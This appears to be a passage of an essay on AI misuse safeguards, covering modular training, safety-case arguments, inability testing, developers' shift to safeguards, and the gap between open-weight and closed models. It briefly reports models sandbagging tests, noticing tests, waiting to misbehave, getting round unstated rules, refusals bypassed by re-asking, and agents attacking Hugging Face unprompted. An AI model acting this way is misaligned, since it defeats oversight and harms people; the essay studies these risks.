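The invented example of 200 people who want to cause a disaster shows the effect. Suppose that the developer publishes the core but keeps the module behind a gate. As before, two people get through, giving 0.1 expected successes. The other 198 use the public core, and 0.2% of them succeed, which adds about 0.4. If the module leaks, all 200 have the full model and ten succeed on average. With a 2% chance of a leak, the overall figure is

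0.98 × 0.496 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.69

A full model behind a gate gave 0.30, and a filtered model open to all gave 0.40. The modular model is worse than either because it has the weaknesses of both. But it is the only one of the three that gives the vetted virologist access to virology knowledge and everyone else a useful model. A developer that publishes the core and destroys the module avoids the leak, but the virologist then loses access to that knowledge.

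The method may nevertheless matter soonest for open-weight releases. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, Amodei named modular training as one promising way to make such releases safer. Anthropic was then under pressure over open-weight models. It was the most prominent company missing from an industry letter defending them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). To address the risk of misuse, Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testers could check a published core by trying to retrain it.

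No outsider can check a hosted model in that way. With ordinary filtering, the cost of a second training run at least discourages a developer from making an unfiltered version for favoured users. GRAM removes that deterrent, since a developer could give its own staff all four modules, its government three and a competitor none, and change any of these in a moment. If the developer turned off a customer's virology module, the customer would see only that the model had become worse at virology, and might attribute this to an update.

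## Were earlier AI systems safe only because they were weak?

Data filters, vetting and removable modules matter only once a model knows enough to be dangerous, and for most of the field's history no model did. GPT-2 couldn't have helped anyone make a pathogen, whoever had access to it. This suggests that AI has been safe so far because the systems were too weak to cause terrible harm. On this view, that safety will disappear as they become more capable.

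The idea is that early models did little harm because they could do little, and that this kind of safety will end as models become more capable. It is also a criticism of today's safeguards, which on this view also depend on immaturity somewhere and may fail just when people need them most.

The claim that earlier AI systems were safe only because they were weak holds for catastrophes but not for harm in general. By 2024, people were already using AI to make fake pornography of real people and to personalise phishing emails (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024). For catastrophes, the best evidence comes from early open-weight models. Anyone with some skill could remove their refusals, and no known catastrophe followed, so refusals can't have been what prevented one.

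But there are other explanations besides weakness. Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and a model was only one of the things those people needed. They also faced the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor stress.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

A developer who says a model is too weak to be dangerous is making an inability argument. This is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds.

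| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
| Control | The system couldn't cause one given the safeguards around it |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe |

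According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an inability argument has to hold even if the system attempts to cause harm. It also has to hold if the model runs on a server that nobody monitors, which is similar to running on a stranger's computer. Data filtering, if it works, therefore supports an inability argument, while vetting and output filters support a control argument. Refusal training supports a trustworthiness argument because it relies on the model behaving well. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning under control, which fits the evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it.

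"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" predicts that developers will at first argue for safety mostly on the grounds that their systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, then that the systems are adequately controlled, and later that they are trustworthy. Eventually, AI systems might become so complex that people would have to defer to AI advisers about them.

### Breaking a claim of inability into testable parts

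No single test can show that a model is unable to help hackers. Goemans and colleagues at GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how a developer could break that claim into smaller ones. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that developers already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use test results to show a model is safe. Writing the argument out makes it easier to see where it could fail.

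The developer first separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new kinds that AI might make possible. It can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for new kinds, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. A developer that has published the model's weights can't keep the last promise.

For familiar attacks, the developer lists specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the attacks that are easiest to carry out, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

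The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real crime. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The model fails the safety test if it helps the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To set that threshold, the developer has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.

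Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that the testers drew out everything the model can do. If the danger involves skilled attackers, the testers give the model tools, try many prompts and fine-tune it on good examples until further effort brings little improvement.

Goemans and colleagues list ways each step could fail, which they call defeaters. A company under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. Governments may keep the most effective attack methods secret, so the list of dangers may leave them out. A hostile state may fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws and get better results than the testers did. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test.

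The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could give each one a probability. Suppose an argument has six steps, each 95% likely to be sound. If they are independent, the chance that all six are sound is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

A faulty step in the argument doesn't make the model dangerous. If the model solves almost none of the challenges, a badly chosen threshold or an overlooked prompt will rarely change the conclusion, but if it scores just below the threshold, either mistake could. AISI therefore says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

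This supports the prediction that safety through weakness ends as ability grows. It also suggests that the argument for safety fails first, because developers lose the ability to rule out danger while the model may still be harmless. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a forum post, says that it is easy to design an AI that is probably safe if the AI can't do anything very impressive.

### When developers stopped relying on inability

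When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model didn't need the company's stronger protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, called AI Safety Level 3, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required them for any model it couldn't show to be sufficiently far below a danger threshold, and also allowed it to apply them early as a precaution.

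By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had taken similar positions on their own models, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. All four companies said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards prevented this.

The post's author had argued earlier that the companies' test reports didn't support their claims that the previous generation of models lacked dangerous abilities. If so, developers relied on their models' inability to do harm for longer than the evidence justified. But the evidence that models had dangerous abilities was also mixed. In tests OpenAI published in February 2026, its models beat the median expert at solving practical virology problems but did worse than the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Results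 like these don't prove that a model is either dangerous or harmless.

In November 2025, about nine months after Anthropic's change on weapons, OpenAI reported that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of "High" capability in cybersecurity, but predicted that its models would reach that level soon. A model has High capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI repeated both the assessment and the prediction for the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex.

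OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High. OpenAI tested its models on professional capture-the-flag challenges, real flaws in web applications and complete attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models had missed the threshold on at least one of these tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex met it on all three.

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag test and scored only slightly higher on the web-flaw test, at 90% compared with 87%. OpenAI uses the web-flaw test to measure consistency, which it had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex. A developer can therefore lose the argument that its model is too weak to be dangerous when the model becomes slightly more reliable, even if it hasn't learned any new kind of attack.

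OpenAI also acknowledged that the tests couldn't prove the model was High, partly because its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder. It switched on the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was High. So both companies stopped relying on the inability argument while they were still unsure what their models could do, as AISI's reasoning would suggest.

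### What took its place

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards for Opus 4 meet its own standard. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. The classifiers are meant to stop an attacker from getting extended help with a weapon. Anthropic doesn't count it as a failure if someone gets a single, commonly available fact, such as the formula for sarin.

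Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security measures to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give Anthropic more time to notice. The measures are meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. The AI Lab Watch post points out that a more capable thief could still steal the weights, and extremists could then get them if the thief sold, published or failed to guard them.

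Developers need a different kind of evidence for such safeguards. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that hires people to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort the attacks take. The developer then estimates how many real attackers this effort would deter. It has to keep updating the estimate after release, because attackers share what they learn.

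### Safeguards that still depend on weakness

A control argument usually contains an inability argument. In AISI's example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Otherwise the model might bypass the safeguards without a malicious user's help.

Some safeguards depend more directly on a model being weak. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when classifiers detect suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, they send the requests to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at cyber tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 also passed such requests to Opus 4.8. This is safe only as long as the substitute is weak, and a developer that always uses last year's best model as the substitute will eventually be sending suspected hackers' requests to a model that is good at hacking.

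Testing also relies partly on models being weak, because a low score is good evidence of inability only if the model is too weak to fake it or if fine-tuning draws out what it is holding back. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered existing models very unlikely to be capable of deliberately failing a test. That is harder to assume for Claude Mythos Preview, which often suspected that it was being tested, although suspecting a test is not the same as deliberately failing it.

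Data filtering is meant to make a model incapable of certain harms by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. This works only while the model can't find or work out what the developer left out, so it depends partly on the model being poor at research and reasoning, two skills that developers are working hard to improve. Clymer and colleagues would also require the model to remain incapable after fine-tuning, which filtered models have done only up to a point. When knowledge can be gained only by experiment, filtering could still work after models become better at research and reasoning, as long as records of the experiments stay hard to find.

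The safety gained by restricting access to a model depends on other people's models being weaker. If anyone can download an equally capable model, vetting the users of the original achieves little. The major developers have acknowledged this in their policies. The AI Lab Watch post quotes clauses in which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to reduce their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Both attached conditions, such as admitting the change publicly. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

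### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

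Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests cyber skill. The table lists the results in order.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap between the best open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
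| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short exercises. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

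These estimates could be off in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skill that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

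Once an open-weight model catches up, its safeguards offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber exercises, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The case of Fable 5 shows how short the protection can be. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, passed Fable 5's general score on November 4, less than five months after the US government's June order. On December 1 Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo, which scored 323, a level Fable 5 had been the first public model to reach. General scores don't measure hacking skill, where the gap seems to be longer, but a restriction on Fable 5 alone would by now be limiting access to a fairly ordinary level of general ability.

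### Does a ban only delay the problem?

The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted much of this a week after the order, in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*. He argued that the danger came from the general rise in AI capabilities, not from any one model. He wrote that other leading models were probably no more than a few months behind Fable, and open ones less than a year behind, so a ban could "at best" delay the problem briefly.

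Schneier's argument depends on rivals building better harnesses as well as training better models. A harness is ordinary software that gives a model tools, combines it with other models and controls how they are used. Building a better one doesn't require a data centre. According to Schneier, a company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model and a sophisticated harness to reproduce the few cyber abilities of Mythos that outsiders could check. Fable differed mostly in needing less expert guidance from the user.

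This is a problem for inability arguments as well as for access restrictions. A developer might test a model carefully, find it harmless and publish the weights, and someone else could then build software around it that makes it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues had raised this problem in 2024, noting that testers are unlikely to find the best software to put around a model. They suggested that developers could monitor progress in such software and reassess their models as it improves, which works better if the developer can still withdraw the model.

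Schneier accepted that a delay might be useful if people used the time to agree on what to do, but saw no mechanism for doing that globally. That is a serious objection if the aim is to govern AI as a whole, but fixing software requires much less agreement. A browser maker can repair its own code without waiting for a treaty, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

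How much defenders gain from a delay depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After three months 73% of the flaws remain, and after six months 53%. If they fix a fifth each month, 51% remain after three months. Doubling the speed of repair therefore removes slightly more flaws than doubling the delay. It is also easier to arrange, since no single developer can control when its rivals catch up.

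Slow repairs can even help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws first therefore lose part of their head start if they deliver the repairs slowly.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did against OpenAI's agents, so the end of the delay has some benefit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They may both be right, which suggests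 that open-weight models will help well-staffed defenders most.

### Is filtering just another form of weakness?

The argument from immaturity applies less well to filtered models than to early ones. GPT-2 was harmless because it was bad at nearly everything, and its ignorance of virology required no decision. A filtered model can be good at almost everything else, and its ignorance is a choice that the developer can repeat with each new model. GPT-2's safety disappeared automatically as models became more capable. Greater general ability can also weaken a filter, but the developer can respond by improving it, as long as the filtered subject can be separated from the rest.

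Parents of a small child face a similar choice about medicine. They can rely on the child being too short to reach the cabinet, which stops working as the child grows. They can also keep no dangerous medicine in the house. That works for longer, but a teenager can walk to a pharmacy, and a parent who needs the medicine won't have it at home.

### Safety without weakness

A capable system could also be safe because of its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it could do harm. Surgeons know how to kill their patients, but patients trust them anyway, partly because of the surgeons' character and partly because of medical boards and courts. If an AI system had trustworthy dispositions, it could stay safe as its abilities grew. Neither filtering nor restricted access makes a model reluctant to do harm.

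It is difficult to show that a model has the right dispositions. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which good behaviour during testing can fail to carry over. The model may meet conditions that the testers didn't try, as when millions of users put more effort into jailbreaks than a small team could. It may also fail badly on an input too rare to have come up in testing. And a model might behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out for advanced systems would probably take fundamental research advances.

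Schneier doubts that current models have anything like the judgement that people take for granted in each other. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to tell them not to snatch a cup from a stranger. An AI system given a goal may treat every unstated rule as something to get round, and nobody can list all the rules in advance. Schneier admitted that his examples were hypothetical, but a real one followed a month later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

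Good dispositions would help most with harm that a model causes on its own initiative, as in that case, where nobody had asked for the attack. They would help less with misuse, because a user can get help by lying about the purpose of a request, and someone who steals the weights can train the good dispositions away.
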